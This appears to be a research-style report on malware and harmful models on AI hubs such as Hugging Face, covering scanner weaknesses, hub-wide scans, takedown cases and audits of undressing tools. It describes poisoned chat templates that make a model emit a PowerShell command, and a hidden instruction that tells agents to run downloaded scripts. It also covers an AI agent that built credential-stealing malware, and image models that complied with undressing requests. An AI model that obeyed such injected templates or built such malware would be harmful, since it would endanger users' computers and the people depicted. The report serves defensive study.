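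Ali and Case later retested some of the tricks. A newer version of PickleScan caught 11 of 15 function calls, but the 15 included several that any blocklist would contain. Five of the ten ways they tested of packaging or disguising a file still got past all four of the scanners they tried that inspect files without running them. Disclosure had led to some improvements, but some of the tricks that Liu and colleagues published in August 2025 still worked against 2026 tools.

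The Keras maintainers needed several attempts to repair its safe mode. Version 3.9 fixed the first weakness by restricting which code a model could use. Digregorio and colleagues then bypassed the restriction, as did a researcher at JFrog, so the maintainers had to tighten the rules again.

The researchers reported a third weakness to Google's security team, which coordinates reports for Keras. The team marked it "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and said that it no longer treated safe mode as a security boundary, but that the Keras developers might disagree. The developers did disagree, and they fixed the weakness in version 3.11.3. It might have stayed open if the researchers had accepted the security team's answer. The Skops maintainers worked directly with the researchers and fixed all three weaknesses in that tool over two releases.

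An earlier report took much longer to resolve. In February 2024, someone reported an insecure way of loading Keras weights to a bug bounty platform, which appears to have rejected the report. Keras fixed the problem 11 months later without publishing an advisory.

A fix also has to reach users. Keras 3.9.0 was the most downloaded version in the three weeks after its release, but the second and third most downloaded versions were both from 2023 and had about 2 million downloads between them.

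Disclosure sometimes improved the scanners as well. After the first Keras weakness became public, Hugging Face announced new Protect AI checks that covered it, and those checks later caught the researchers' test file. Digregorio and colleagues also sent Hugging Face their full paper before releasing it, but they report no change to the "Safe" label on Skops files. Pradhan and colleagues wrote that they would inform Hugging Face, PyTorch and Trail of Bits about their attacks, and they report no fixes.

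### Running the model and watching what it does

Ali and Case's ModelShield looks for malware by its behaviour instead of by the names of the functions it calls. It loads and runs each model in an isolated process on Linux and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to another computer. It separates the model's requests from those of the surrounding software, then checks them for 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. An attacker can disguise a function call, but malware that steals a password file still has to open the file and send it somewhere. ModelShield detected all 29 disguised attacks that Ali and Case took from earlier research.

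On the 336 shared files, it raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the 84 labeled malicious. Of those 37, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and 16 of these only printed text. Four others were defective, and one contained no malicious code. The remaining nine needed Windows or software that the test system lacked.

Kellas and colleagues took 82 of their 84 samples from malicious files that two earlier scanners had found on Hugging Face, and made the other two themselves. The collection therefore leaves out malware that both scanners missed, and a tool gets full credit for flagging a harmless demonstration. For these reasons, the samples can't show what share of real attacks a hub would stop. The choice of samples can also change a tool's results substantially. ModelTracer caught 52% of the malicious files in this set and 89% of those that Pradhan and colleagues made.

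Laboratory sets also contain a far higher share of malware than hubs do, and a quarter of the files in this one are malicious. When Ali and Case ran the other scanners on 10,000 models from their survey of public hubs, the scanners together flagged 565, and a manual check confirmed only 8 as malicious. A reviewer would have had to check about 70 flagged models for each malicious one. ModelShield detected five of the eight. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their malicious code could run, and the other read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it.

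A scanner that runs models can also miss malware that waits for a certain date or input. ModelShield, which runs models, takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, about five times as long as ModelScan. Ali and Case estimate that one copy of ModelShield could check nearly 4,900 models a day, and they recommend using it alongside scanners that only read the files.

ModelShield also found four samples of real malware on Hugging Face between March and August 2026. One was disguised as a version of the language model Qwen2 and gave an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. It stayed on the hub for three days and was downloaded 108 times, and none of the hub's scanners detected it.

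The file used a packaging method that Liu and colleagues had described seven months earlier, and Ali and Case know of no previous use by a real attacker. At least one technique described in research had thus reached the public hub before its scanners could recognise it, though the attacker may have discovered it independently rather than learned it from the paper.

A second sample collected information about the victim's computer and sent it to outside servers. ModelShield found one of the other two samples within an hour of its upload and the other within three hours. The first already had 126 downloads, though automated programs probably accounted for many of them.

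## Malware found on hubs: full scans and takedown records

ModelShield's four finds prove that real malware reaches Hugging Face, but they don't show how common it is. Three much larger scans covered most or all of the hub's models, and the highest share they flagged is about 24,000 times the lowest.

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes MalHug, a scanner that ran for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face inside Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and detected 91 malicious models. Protect AI, whose scanner Hugging Face uses, reported in 2025 that about 51,700 models had unsafe or suspicious features. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that Malspark, an open-source security project, scanned every public model repository on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious ones.

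| Scan | What it covered | What it looked for | Found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug, 2024 | Over 705,000 models | Harmful code in pickle-type and Keras files | 91 models | 0.013% |
| Protect AI, to April 2025 | Over 4 million scans of 1.4 million repositories | Unsafe or suspicious features in many formats | About 51,700 models | 1.3% of the number of scans, 3.7% of repositories |
| Malspark, November 2026 | 3,273,389 repositories | Poisoned chat templates and programs hidden in GGUF files | 5 repositories | 0.00015% |

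### Why the counts differ

Some of the difference comes from what each scan counted. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) explain in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* that Protect AI's result covers 4 million scans spread over 1.4 million repositories. The 51,700 models it reported equal about 3.7% of the repositories. The often-quoted figure of 1.3% treats the 4 million scans as models.

Malspark's share of all repositories looks tiny partly because most of them contain no GGUF file. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 do. Five is 0.0022% of that number, about 14 times Malspark's share of all repositories.

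The scanners also differed in where they searched. MalHug extracts the code from a pickle or Keras file and traces how data moves through it, checking, for example, whether text fetched from the internet reaches a function that executes it. It then compares the code with known attack patterns. Its finds included reverse shells, which connect the victim's computer to the attacker's and wait for commands, and programs that stole browser passwords. MalHug also checked the scripts that load datasets and found nine malicious scripts among 176,000 datasets.

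Zhao and colleagues classed GGUF as secure because they knew of no way to make a GGUF file run code when it loads. The five malicious models Malspark found do not run code on loading either, but attack by other means. MalHug would have skipped all five, while Malspark checked for poisoned templates and for data hidden behind a model's weights. At MalHug's rate, a hub of 3.27 million models would hold about 420 malicious ones. The other 400 or so would mostly be in pickle files, so Malspark's count of five is not evidence that they have disappeared.

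Scan results also depend on timing. A scanner that runs for three months can catch a model that is online for only a few days, whereas Malspark recorded what was on the hub on a single day. Hugging Face had disabled 13 repositories belonging to another attacker two days before that, so they couldn't appear in Malspark's count.

### Unsafe files and malicious files

Protect AI's count is so much higher mainly because it includes files that are unsafe but not malicious. Its scanner flags features that an attacker could use, such as code that runs when a model loads. The results go into a public database called Insights DB, which Palo Alto Networks now hosts. In one typical entry, a small fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 is labeled "Suspicious" because the file runs code on loading. The entry identifies no theft, remote control or other harm.

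In Ali and Case's manual check, only 8 of 565 flagged models proved malicious. If the same proportion held for Protect AI's 51,700 flagged models, about 730 would be malicious. That is 0.05% of the repositories, or roughly four times MalHug's rate. The calculation is crude because the two groups used different scanners, but it suggests that most of the gap between Protect AI and MalHug comes from their different definitions.

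The label "malicious" is hard to apply consistently because security researchers upload working attacks to test the hub or demonstrate a weakness. In early 2024, JFrog found roughly 100 models that did something hidden and unwanted when loaded. According to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, JFrog considered only 10 "truly malicious", and most of the rest looked like harmless demonstrations.

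One model in that group, goober2, tried to open a reverse shell. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* points out that it and many others apparently came from KREONET, a South Korean research network, so their makers may have been security researchers. Someone who loads goober2 by mistake still gives a stranger control of their computer, but counting every such model as a criminal's work could greatly overstate the number of criminals on the hub. MalHug classifies code by what it does, so the 91 models it flagged may also include some demonstrations.

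People sometimes mistake security research for malware. In *Illegal or restricted content*, Lionhearrtt reported a 44-byte GGUF file to Hugging Face as suspicious. A reply explained that the file demonstrated a missing check in a program that reads GGUF files, and that the repository described the weakness and a proposed fix. Lionhearrtt apologised. If a hub removed every such file, maintainers would lose evidence they need to fix these weaknesses.

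### Flagged models in other people's software

Many developers write a model's name into their software, which downloads the model from the hub when it runs. In October 2026 Nguyen and colleagues published the first large study of how models flagged in Insights DB spread this way. They started with the 16,977 models in the database in January 2026. This is far fewer than the 51,700 Protect AI had reported, perhaps because uploaders had deleted some or because the two figures measure different things.

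Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for each model's exact name. The names of 3,757 models (22.1%) appeared in over 21,000 places across more than 5,000 projects. They also counted 185 software packages, 419 fine-tuned models and more than 1,200 Spaces that used or descended from a flagged model.

The study's main example is a sentiment classifier, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. Insights DB flags it because its pickle file could run arbitrary code. The model has over 655,000 downloads and appears in 449 GitHub projects and 82 Spaces. Developers have fine-tuned it into 24 further models, some of which kept the risky format. Nothing in the study suggests that the model has been used in an attack, but the example shows how far one could spread if someone took over the account and replaced the file.

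A model's name in a program doesn't prove that the program loads the model, and the search couldn't cover private code or renamed copies. Nguyen and colleagues looked more closely at 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 projects. None of the recurring patterns included a check on where the model came from or what it contained. Developers often switched off a protective setting or relied on the loading library's defaults. PyTorch now uses its restricted mode by default, but only for people who have updated.

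Warnings on hubs are less effective when programs fetch models by name. A person browsing Hugging Face may notice an "Unsafe" label on a model's page, but a program fetching the model never displays that page. Removing the model works better because the next download fails, but it can create a new danger if the name becomes available for others to register. Zhao and colleagues describe attackers who register abandoned names once used by respected organisations, so that old programs fetch the attacker's file.

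### Six takedown cases

Public reports of individual cases show more clearly what happens after someone finds malware. The table covers six cases, with a dash where there is no firm date or figure.

| Case | Who found it | Uploaded | Found | Made public | Removed | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models with reverse shells | ReversingLabs | – | – | February 2025 | – | – |
| Fake Qwen2 with a reverse shell | ModelShield's developers | About 27 March 2026 | 30 March | – | After the finders reported it | 108 |
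| Fake OpenAI privacy filter | HiddenLayer | – | 7 May 2026 | 7 May | On or soon after 7 May | About 244,000, probably inflated |
| Copied Qwen2 models | Pluto Security | – | – | By 31 October 2026 | – | – |
| 13 repositories made by an AI agent | JFrog | 24 November 2026 | 24 November | 24 November | 24 November | No known victim |
| Five GGUF models | Malspark | 21–24 November 2026 | 26 November | 27 November | 27 or 28 November | 2,807 by 28 November |

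The attackers in the first case hid their code from PickleScan by compressing the files in an unusual way, according to PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face*. ReversingLabs, the security company that found the two models, named the technique "nullifAI".

Two of the cases used the name of Qwen2, a popular Chinese language model, but they appear to be unrelated. The March 2026 case was a 10.2 KB pickle file with no model in it. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* ("They wanted to run Qwen2, but ran a crypto farm") that the copies in the October case mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. One of the most popular copies also contained no working model, so anyone who tried to use it should have noticed something wrong, but the miner could already have been running by then.

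The fake OpenAI repository was more carefully disguised. The attacker gave it a name similar to that of Privacy Filter, a real OpenAI model, and copied that model's card almost word for word, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The repository also contained a small program, loader.py, which downloaded password-stealing malware onto Windows computers.

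This repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models. The Hacker News (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, or nearly four downloads a second. Both HiddenLayer and The Hacker News suspected that the attacker had inflated the numbers. If so, the fake downloads were part of the attack, making the repository more visible to real users who take popularity as a sign of quality. Further analysis turned up six more repositories with a similar loader, all from one account and named after well-known models.

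### An attacker that robbed itself

The campaign JFrog found on 24 November 2026 was unusual because an AI agent apparently carried out most of it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's investigation. The agent, ARTEX, ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and uploaded a fake version of the language model Llama 3.2. The fake model's configuration file pointed to Python programs in the same repository. Anyone who loaded the model with a setting that trusts the uploader's code would run those programs, which collected passwords and access keys.

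Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The program worked as designed and stole the agent's secrets, including an OpenAI key and a database password. It also exposed the agent's task list, which showed that the machine was running a phishing server. JFrog couldn't identify the person directing the agent.

About five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model with no weights. Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning. They include JFrog's scanner, so a company's automatic tool can apparently miss what its own researchers find by investigation.

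Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Only two were finished malicious models, while nine were tests of another way to attack the software that loads models and two were for storing stolen data. Counting repositories would therefore make this campaign look more than twice as large as Malspark's, although it produced fewer malicious models and had no known victim.

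### When the Malspark models came down

The five models Malspark found came from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, which both advertised their models as uncensored to attract users. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives most of the technical history. A RAT, or remote access trojan, is a program that lets an attacker control a computer from elsewhere.

Mir2k hid such a program, called ollie, at the end of two model files. Programs that run GGUF models read only the parts listed in the file's header and ignore anything after the weights, so both models worked normally. Mir2k uploaded them on 22 and 24 November with harmless chat templates. On 26 November it replaced both templates with versions that instructed the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the command language built into Windows. If the user ran that line, it extracted ollie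 from the model file and started it. Ollie could then steal saved passwords, record the screen and webcam, and mine cryptocurrency.

The three timdedid models targeted AI agents that can run commands. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

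Hugging Face removed all five of these models on 27 or 28 November, within about a day of Malspark's report, although published accounts disagree about whether it did. Düzgün's report of 27 November describes them as still online. ThreatRoundup repeated this on 2 December, but it was giving Malspark's finding of 27 November and did not present it as a new check. Faisal reported on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled all five for breaching its content policy. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, confirmed this on 29 November by querying the hub directly.

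Timdedid had also uploaded one of the models, under another name, to the public library of Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers. That copy was still available when Cornelißen checked its page on 29 November, at least a day after Hugging Face had acted. Cornelißen did not download the model, but the page showed 173 downloads, and the model file's digital fingerprint was identical to that of the malicious file on Hugging Face. The copy contained the hidden instruction for agents, but not the ollie trojan.

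Nobody has established how many computers the trojan infected. Malspark's title refers to more than 2,400 victims, but its text says that 2,428 is a count of downloads and that the number of people may be lower. The download count had risen to 2,807 by 28 November. People who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the trojan without the template that triggers it, and later users still had to run the command themselves.

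### How fast the hub acts

In the cases with usable dates, Hugging Face acted quickly once an outsider identified the malware. It removed the 13 repositories JFrog identified on the day they were uploaded, and the five models Malspark identified within about two days of the scan. The fake OpenAI repository was still trending when HiddenLayer published the first version of its report on 7 May, and an updated version records the removal.

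Finding the malware took longer than removing it. The fake Qwen2 was online for three days in March before anyone reported it, and the first timdedid model for five. Better automatic detection would probably save more time than a faster removal team. However, the records are skewed towards cases that companies chose to publicise. A report that the hub ignored for months might never reach the news, or might appear only as a complaint on social media.

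Scanning only at upload would not have been enough to stop Mir2k, because the trojan was in the files from the start but the trigger arrived up to four days later. A hub needs to rescan a model whenever its uploader changes it and compare the new version with the old. A developer can protect a project by specifying the exact version it downloads, so later changes don't affect it.

Hugging Face's virus scan also skips files of 2 GB or more, according to the hub's documentation, cited by Cornelißen. Many language models are larger than that, including most versions of the 9-billion-parameter model in which Mir2k hid its trojan. When Malspark tried antivirus programs and pickle scanners on the live files, none flagged them.

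### Who finds it, and who else needs to know

Outsiders, mostly security companies, found the malware in all six cases. Some of these companies sell scanning products, so they gain from finding malware and from making it sound widespread. That incentive has led them to do much free investigative work for hubs, and it also explains some of the larger numbers in headlines.

The six cases can't show how much malware Hugging Face catches by itself. When one of its scanners flags a file and the uploader deletes it, or when staff quietly close an account, no company has a discovery to announce. A regular report from Hugging Face listing the number of removals and who found each one would be much better evidence than a collection of news stories.

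HiddenLayer and Malspark both published while the malware was still available. This normally goes against coordinated disclosure, but the attacker already knows about a malicious model, and a public warning can protect people before the hub acts. The main drawback is that curious people can also use the report to find the file. Some of the 379 downloads added between Malspark's count and the check on 28 November may have come from researchers who wanted to examine it.

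Removing a model doesn't help people who have already downloaded it, but shutting down the attacker's server may. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) records that the March Qwen2 file connected to a rented Amazon server in Singapore. The people who found the file reported it to Hugging Face and to Amazon's cloud business, which could cut off the attacker's control of computers already running it.

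Hugging Face could do something similar by itself in the ARTEX case, because the malware sent stolen data to repositories on the hub. There was no obvious server to close in the ollie case, because that malware communicated through Tor, a network that hides the location of both sides.

The Ollama copy is the clearest failure of coordination in these records. Hugging Face had disabled the original and Malspark had published its fingerprint, yet the same file remained in another public library. An automatic exchange of fingerprints between hubs would have caught it, along with the three identical timdedid models on Hugging Face. An attacker can defeat such an exchange by changing a single byte, but it would take little effort to run and would catch exact copies like these.

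### Malware outside the models

The hub-wide scans mostly examined models, but attackers also use other parts of the hub. In December 2026, JFrog reported 3,501 Spaces that advertised computer game cheats. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware Lures* (2026), the Spaces were connected to 1,559 GitHub repositories, and one installer contained a program that steals passwords from Windows computers. The targets were gamers, including children who play Roblox, and may never have heard of Hugging Face.

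GitHub users can star a project to show that they like it. CyberSec24's *Fake Game Cheats on GitHub and Hugging Face Spread Malware* (2026) reports that some of the accounts in this campaign exchanged roughly 340,000 stars to make new pages look trustworthy. Antipov's *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* (2026) gives the pace in its title as a new malicious repository every 30 seconds. At that rate, the attackers could replace all 5,060 pages in less than two days, so reporting pages one at a time would not keep up. The two sites would need to identify what the accounts have in common and remove them together.

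Attackers can also use a hub for storage. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious package for JavaScript programmers. Its operator first kept the malware on Hugging Face, then began storing stolen data in private datasets there. The victims did not download an AI model, and a scan of public models would not find the stolen data.

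All these counts exclude undetected malware. Running two independent scanners on the same files would give a rough estimate of how much both had missed. Suppose one found 40 malicious models and the other found 30, including 20 that the first had also found. The second scanner would have caught half of the first scanner's 40, so its 30 finds would suggest a total of about 60. Together they would have found 50 and missed about 10. The three hub-wide scans can't provide such an estimate because they looked for different things in different years. Even a proper comparison would probably underestimate the missed malware, since scanners with similar blocklists tend to miss the same files.

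## Audits of how hubs enforce their rules on harmful models

Malware scanners cannot catch a model that digitally undresses people, because the file contains no malicious code. Hugging Face deals with such models mainly through a written content policy and user reports. Journalists and researchers have checked the company's enforcement several times since 2025 and found many models and Spaces that appear to break the policy, including some that stayed online after Hugging Face received links to them.

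### What the content policy forbids

Hugging Face's content policy bans sexual content "used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, which tracks changes to the document. The policy also bans hate speech, terrorist content and violations of privacy. It calls clear breaches "Restricted Content" and makes them "subject to immediate action", as ConductAtlas records. In *Announcing our new Community Policy*, Hugging Face says it wanted to protect users' consent both to what they see and to how other people represent them.

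These rules fit finished images better than the tools that make them. A small add-on file that lets an image generator reproduce an actress's face is not itself a sexual image. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* points out that such a model produces sexual content only if somebody chooses to make it. Uploaders have a duty to reduce the risk of misuse before they upload anything, but ConductAtlas describes that duty as covering files that could generate child abuse or pro-terror material and does not mention sexual images of adults.

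The software-sharing site GitHub has a clearer rule. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy bans projects that are designed for making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or that encourage people to make it. GitHub looks at the whole project, including its configuration and marketing, so an innocent file name would not exempt a tool whose description advertises undressing people.

Hugging Face can delete an upload and suspend the uploader's account. The uploader can contest the decision by email, and the company promises to review the complaint, according to ConductAtlas. Milder measures mostly depend on the uploader. A "not for all audiences" tag puts a warning on the model's page, but ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Model Card Guidelines* explains that visitors can click through it. An uploader can also gate a model, which requires people to accept conditions before they download the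 files. Gating may discourage casual misuse, but it can also keep auditors out.

A licence can forbid sexual deepfakes, but Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, call such terms effectively unenforceable for open-weight models. They examined ten popular families of video models and found that only five had licences that mentioned non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Stable Video Diffusion's licence covers NCII at some length, yet the model accounted for 46% of the search results they collected from sexual forums on Reddit, compared with 24% of those from ordinary forums.

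### The models that moved from Civitai

Civitai, a site for sharing image and video generators, was the main hub for models of real people until 2025. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched the public descriptions of thousands of models on Civitai and Hugging Face and found almost 35,000, mostly on Civitai, that imitated identifiable people. Users had downloaded these models nearly 15 million times since November 2022. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's summary, also titled *Deepfakes on Demand*, 96% of the models targeted women, and many showed signs that their makers intended them for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

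Hawkins and colleagues identified models by their names, descriptions and tags, and did not test what each model could produce. The count therefore includes some likenesses that nobody has used for sexual images, and it misses models whose uploaders left out the person's name. It is good evidence that the models were easy to find and that their targets were overwhelmingly women, but weaker evidence of how many abusive images people made with them.

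In May 2025 Civitai banned models designed to recreate real people, after new regulations and pressure from payment processors. Kamachee and colleagues report that users then organised to save the banned models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

These copies were fairly easy to find. An archive site listed the deleted Civitai models and linked each one to its copies on Hugging Face. 404 Media entered two researchers' list of models into the site and followed the links. Hugging Face could have used the same public site to find files to review.

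The models were still available more than a week after that report, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. One produced sexual content with the teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Transformer sent Hugging Face the address of every model it had reviewed. The company removed some models but left others, including a video model whose description referred to a film the actress made at 15. The most prolific uploaders' accounts also remained open. A Hugging Face spokesperson said the company was always working to identify violations and asked people to report any they found.

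It is less clear how long Hugging Face had known about the worst models. Kamachee and colleagues write that some stayed up for nearly five months despite multiple requests. Transformer reports that one model had been on the hub for almost five months, but not that complaints had been ignored for that long. That model appeared on Hugging Face before Civitai's ban, so the hub already had a problem by then. Transformer's main criticism is that Hugging Face had a list of addresses and acted on only part of it, which doesn't depend on the dates.

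Civitai's ban probably still did some good. If the counts are roughly comparable, the 5,000 models that moved were about one in seven of those that Hawkins and colleagues had found. The copies were also harder to use, because people needed the archive site to learn what many of them did. But within weeks, the banned models had become a moderation problem for Hugging Face. A shared list of file fingerprints would have let Hugging Face block exact copies as they arrived, and could have caught the trojan that survived in Ollama's library.

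Nobody has a reliable count of how many harmful models remain on the hubs. In January 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words that often serve as coded labels for abusive models, and got more than 26,000 results. But the words included "girl" and "realistic", and the researchers acknowledge that having such a word in its name is not clear evidence of a model's purpose. In June 2026 Transformer reported that Hugging Face was hosting nudification tools aimed at a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet and other senior American politicians.

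### The AI Forensics audit

In the summer of 2026, AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms, tried to find out whether tools work and whether anyone uses them for abuse, which counting suspicious names can't establish. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) focused on Spaces, which need no technical skill to use. They reviewed the code of popular Spaces, tested the models behind leading image editors, and set up their own Spaces to record what people asked for.

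For the code review, the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories on 25 June 2026 and kept those that produced images or video. Senator Margaret Hassan later put the number of Spaces kept at nearly 500, in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). A language model, GLM-5.2, searched each Space's source code for checks on requests or results.

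Only 3% of the Spaces, or about 15, checked their outputs, and none checked the user's text or photograph. Most of the 15 used a ready-made function from the image generator Stable Diffusion that returns an error if a new image looks sexually explicit. The other uploaders could have added the same check, although it would also have blocked consensual images.

The review covered only the code in the Spaces. A Space may pass requests to an outside company that filters them, or run a model trained to refuse harmful ones, and neither protection would necessarily be visible in the code. Some Spaces that produce images may also have little need for a filter, such as those that can only remove a background. Bouchaud and Semenzin do not give an error rate for the language model used to review the code. Even if it had missed half the filters, only about 6% of the Spaces would have had one.

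In the second test, the auditors checked whether the models themselves would refuse. They gave nine models, which powered the image editors Hugging Face ranked highest for relevance, an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a plain six-word request to show her topless. Seven complied. The auditors tried no tricks or rewording, so the other two might also have complied with a more determined user.

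The auditors took these nine models from the top of the hub's default ranking, which is not a count of users, although several news reports called them the most popular or most used tools. The audit shows that someone who searched the hub and picked from the first results would quickly find an image editor that complied, but not what share of all the hub's image editors would. Commercial services are more restrictive. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, though determined users have found ways round their filters too.

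### A week of requests

To learn what people wanted from these tools, the auditors published their own image-editing Spaces, which they did not advertise as sexual. Visitors could upload a photograph and type an instruction. The Space recorded both and returned a generic error message instead of an image. In one week, the auditors collected 1,081 requests in 33 languages, not counting duplicates.

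Bouchaud and Semenzin give most of their results as percentages of other percentages. The table converts them to approximate counts.

| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct requests | – | 1,081 |
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualising the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| The same, where the person was a woman | 95% of those 655 | 622 |
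| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Involving a recognisable public figure | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

The last row differs sharply from the pattern on Civitai, where many models imitated celebrities. A model of one person's face takes some effort to make and attracts more users if the person is famous. An image editor needs only a photograph, so it works equally well on a neighbour or a colleague. Such victims have no publicist or lawyer watching the hub for them, and a search for famous names would not find these editors.

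Another language model, Google's Gemma 4, did most of the sorting, partly to spare the researchers from looking at the material. They checked some of its decisions by hand but published no error rate. It is usually easy to tell whether a request is sexual, so the 73% is probably about right. Judging someone's age from a photograph is much harder. If the model had mistaken only 3% of the adults for minors, more than 20 of the 53 cases would be errors. It could also have missed some teenagers.

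In a later technical note, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, the auditors gave a slightly different figure for children, "up to 4.5%" of cases (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026). This appears to be a share of all requests, or about 49. The original 53 would be 4.9%. Rounding does not fully account for the difference, and the note does not explain it. On either count, people made roughly 50 such requests in a week to a few unknown Spaces.

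The auditors counted requests, and the number of people who made them could be much smaller. They stored no account names or network addresses, so they could not tell whether one visitor had made dozens of different requests. The error message may have encouraged repeated attempts, because someone who thought their wording had caused the error would try again with a new sentence, and each version could count as a distinct request. The auditors also could not tell how many of the photographs showed real people, so 655 is not a count of victims.

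Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a lower bound for Spaces of this kind because theirs did not mention sexual content. That is reasonable when comparing it with Spaces that advertise undressing, but the figure is a poorer guide to image editing on the hub in general. Many well-known services will restore an old photograph but refuse to undress a stranger, so people who want the latter look elsewhere. A new and unfamiliar Space may therefore attract an unusually large share of them.

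The design also raised ethical problems. Recording so little protected visitors' privacy, but nobody could trace the people who had asked for sexual images of children. The auditors also held photographs of people who had never agreed to take part, although the Spaces told visitors not to submit personal information or pictures they had no right to use. The error message let the auditors measure demand without producing the requested images. Producing them would have been far worse, and probably a crime in the cases involving minors.

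They also found, without needing an experiment, that some users had published comparisons of undressing services on Hugging Face, with prices and scores for how well each service preserved the victim's face. Such a post has an obvious purpose, unlike an image editor with many uses, and a simple text search could find it.

### What happened after the audit

AI Forensics told Hugging Face about its findings before publishing them on 28 July 2026, and included some of the company's comments in the report. This was close to the coordinated disclosure that security researchers practise. Advance notice made sense because the hub could disable the Spaces without the uploaders' help. The auditors worried that publicity would lead more people to the tools, but decided that not publishing would be worse because so many people had already found them.

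Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, responded within days. On 30 July she wrote to Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, to ask how the company reviewed Spaces before they went online, how many it had identified as capable of producing NCII, and how many it had removed. She also asked how a woman could report that someone had used a Space on her picture. She set a deadline of 20 August for answers.

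*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* ("Hugging Face faces the problem of AI models"; Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Childhood, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom. The OECD's incident monitor also covered the audit, but somewhat distorted it. The machine-written summary in its *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) describes models that easily generate such images of women and children. The auditors tested the models on an artificial picture of one woman and never tried to generate an image of a child.

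Hugging Face gave its main response to the magazine WIRED. According to Hassan's letter, the company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some image-editor developers had adopted and said it was working on the problem. It also said that screening every request and result on the hub was technically impossible.

The technical argument against filtering Spaces is that they can contain almost any code. Hugging Face supplies the computer, but each uploader decides how the program receives a photograph and returns a result, so there is no single place to put a filter. AI Forensics responded with a working detector, which it announced on 5 August, according to its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026).

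The detector sends a Space a test picture of a person and a request to undress them. One program then checks the result for nudity or other sexual content, and another compares the face in the result with the face in the original. If the output is sexual and the face still matches, the Space can produce NCII. The face comparison is important because a sexual image of an invented person is not NCII, and a nudity filter alone would flag a lot of legal material.

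Bouchaud and Faddoul used existing open-source programs for both checks. They found that 83% of the 55 image-editing Spaces then trending used the same toolkit, Gradio, which gives most applications a standard interface for receiving requests from other programs. The detector could therefore test most of these Spaces automatically, even though their internal code varied.

Hugging Face and the auditors could both be right, because they were discussing different things. Filtering every request across thousands of unrelated programs may well be impractical, but the detector only has to check periodically what each Space will do. The hub could then disable the Space or require its owner to add a filter. Hugging Face already scans files for malware in a similar way, without monitoring what every user does with them.

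The published evidence for the detector is thin. Bouchaud and Faddoul report that it found "multiple" Spaces capable of undressing people in August, but not how many they tested, how many it missed or how often it raised a false alarm. Its results also depend on how similar two faces must be to count as a match, a threshold someone has to choose. A Space could be built to recognise the test picture and withhold sexual output only during the audit. Sexual content is also hard to define, since some people had asked the auditors' Spaces to put clothed women in sexualised poses.

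The detector also has a large gap in coverage, because a model trained on an actress's face can generate her from a text description, leaving no original photograph to compare. Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest adding a program that recognises celebrities. Without one, the detector would miss most of the models that came from Civitai, which are in any case downloadable files rather than Spaces.

It is hard to tell what Hugging Face changed. The company promised to close the "gap" but gave no public timetable, and the accounts of the audit mention no new rule for image editors and no number of Spaces removed. The detector was still finding offending Spaces in August, after the company had been notified privately and the problem had received a good deal of publicity. *Hugging Face*, a public guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says that the company reports removing models that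 break its policies, but that reports of harmful uploads have continued.

### The European ban of December 2026

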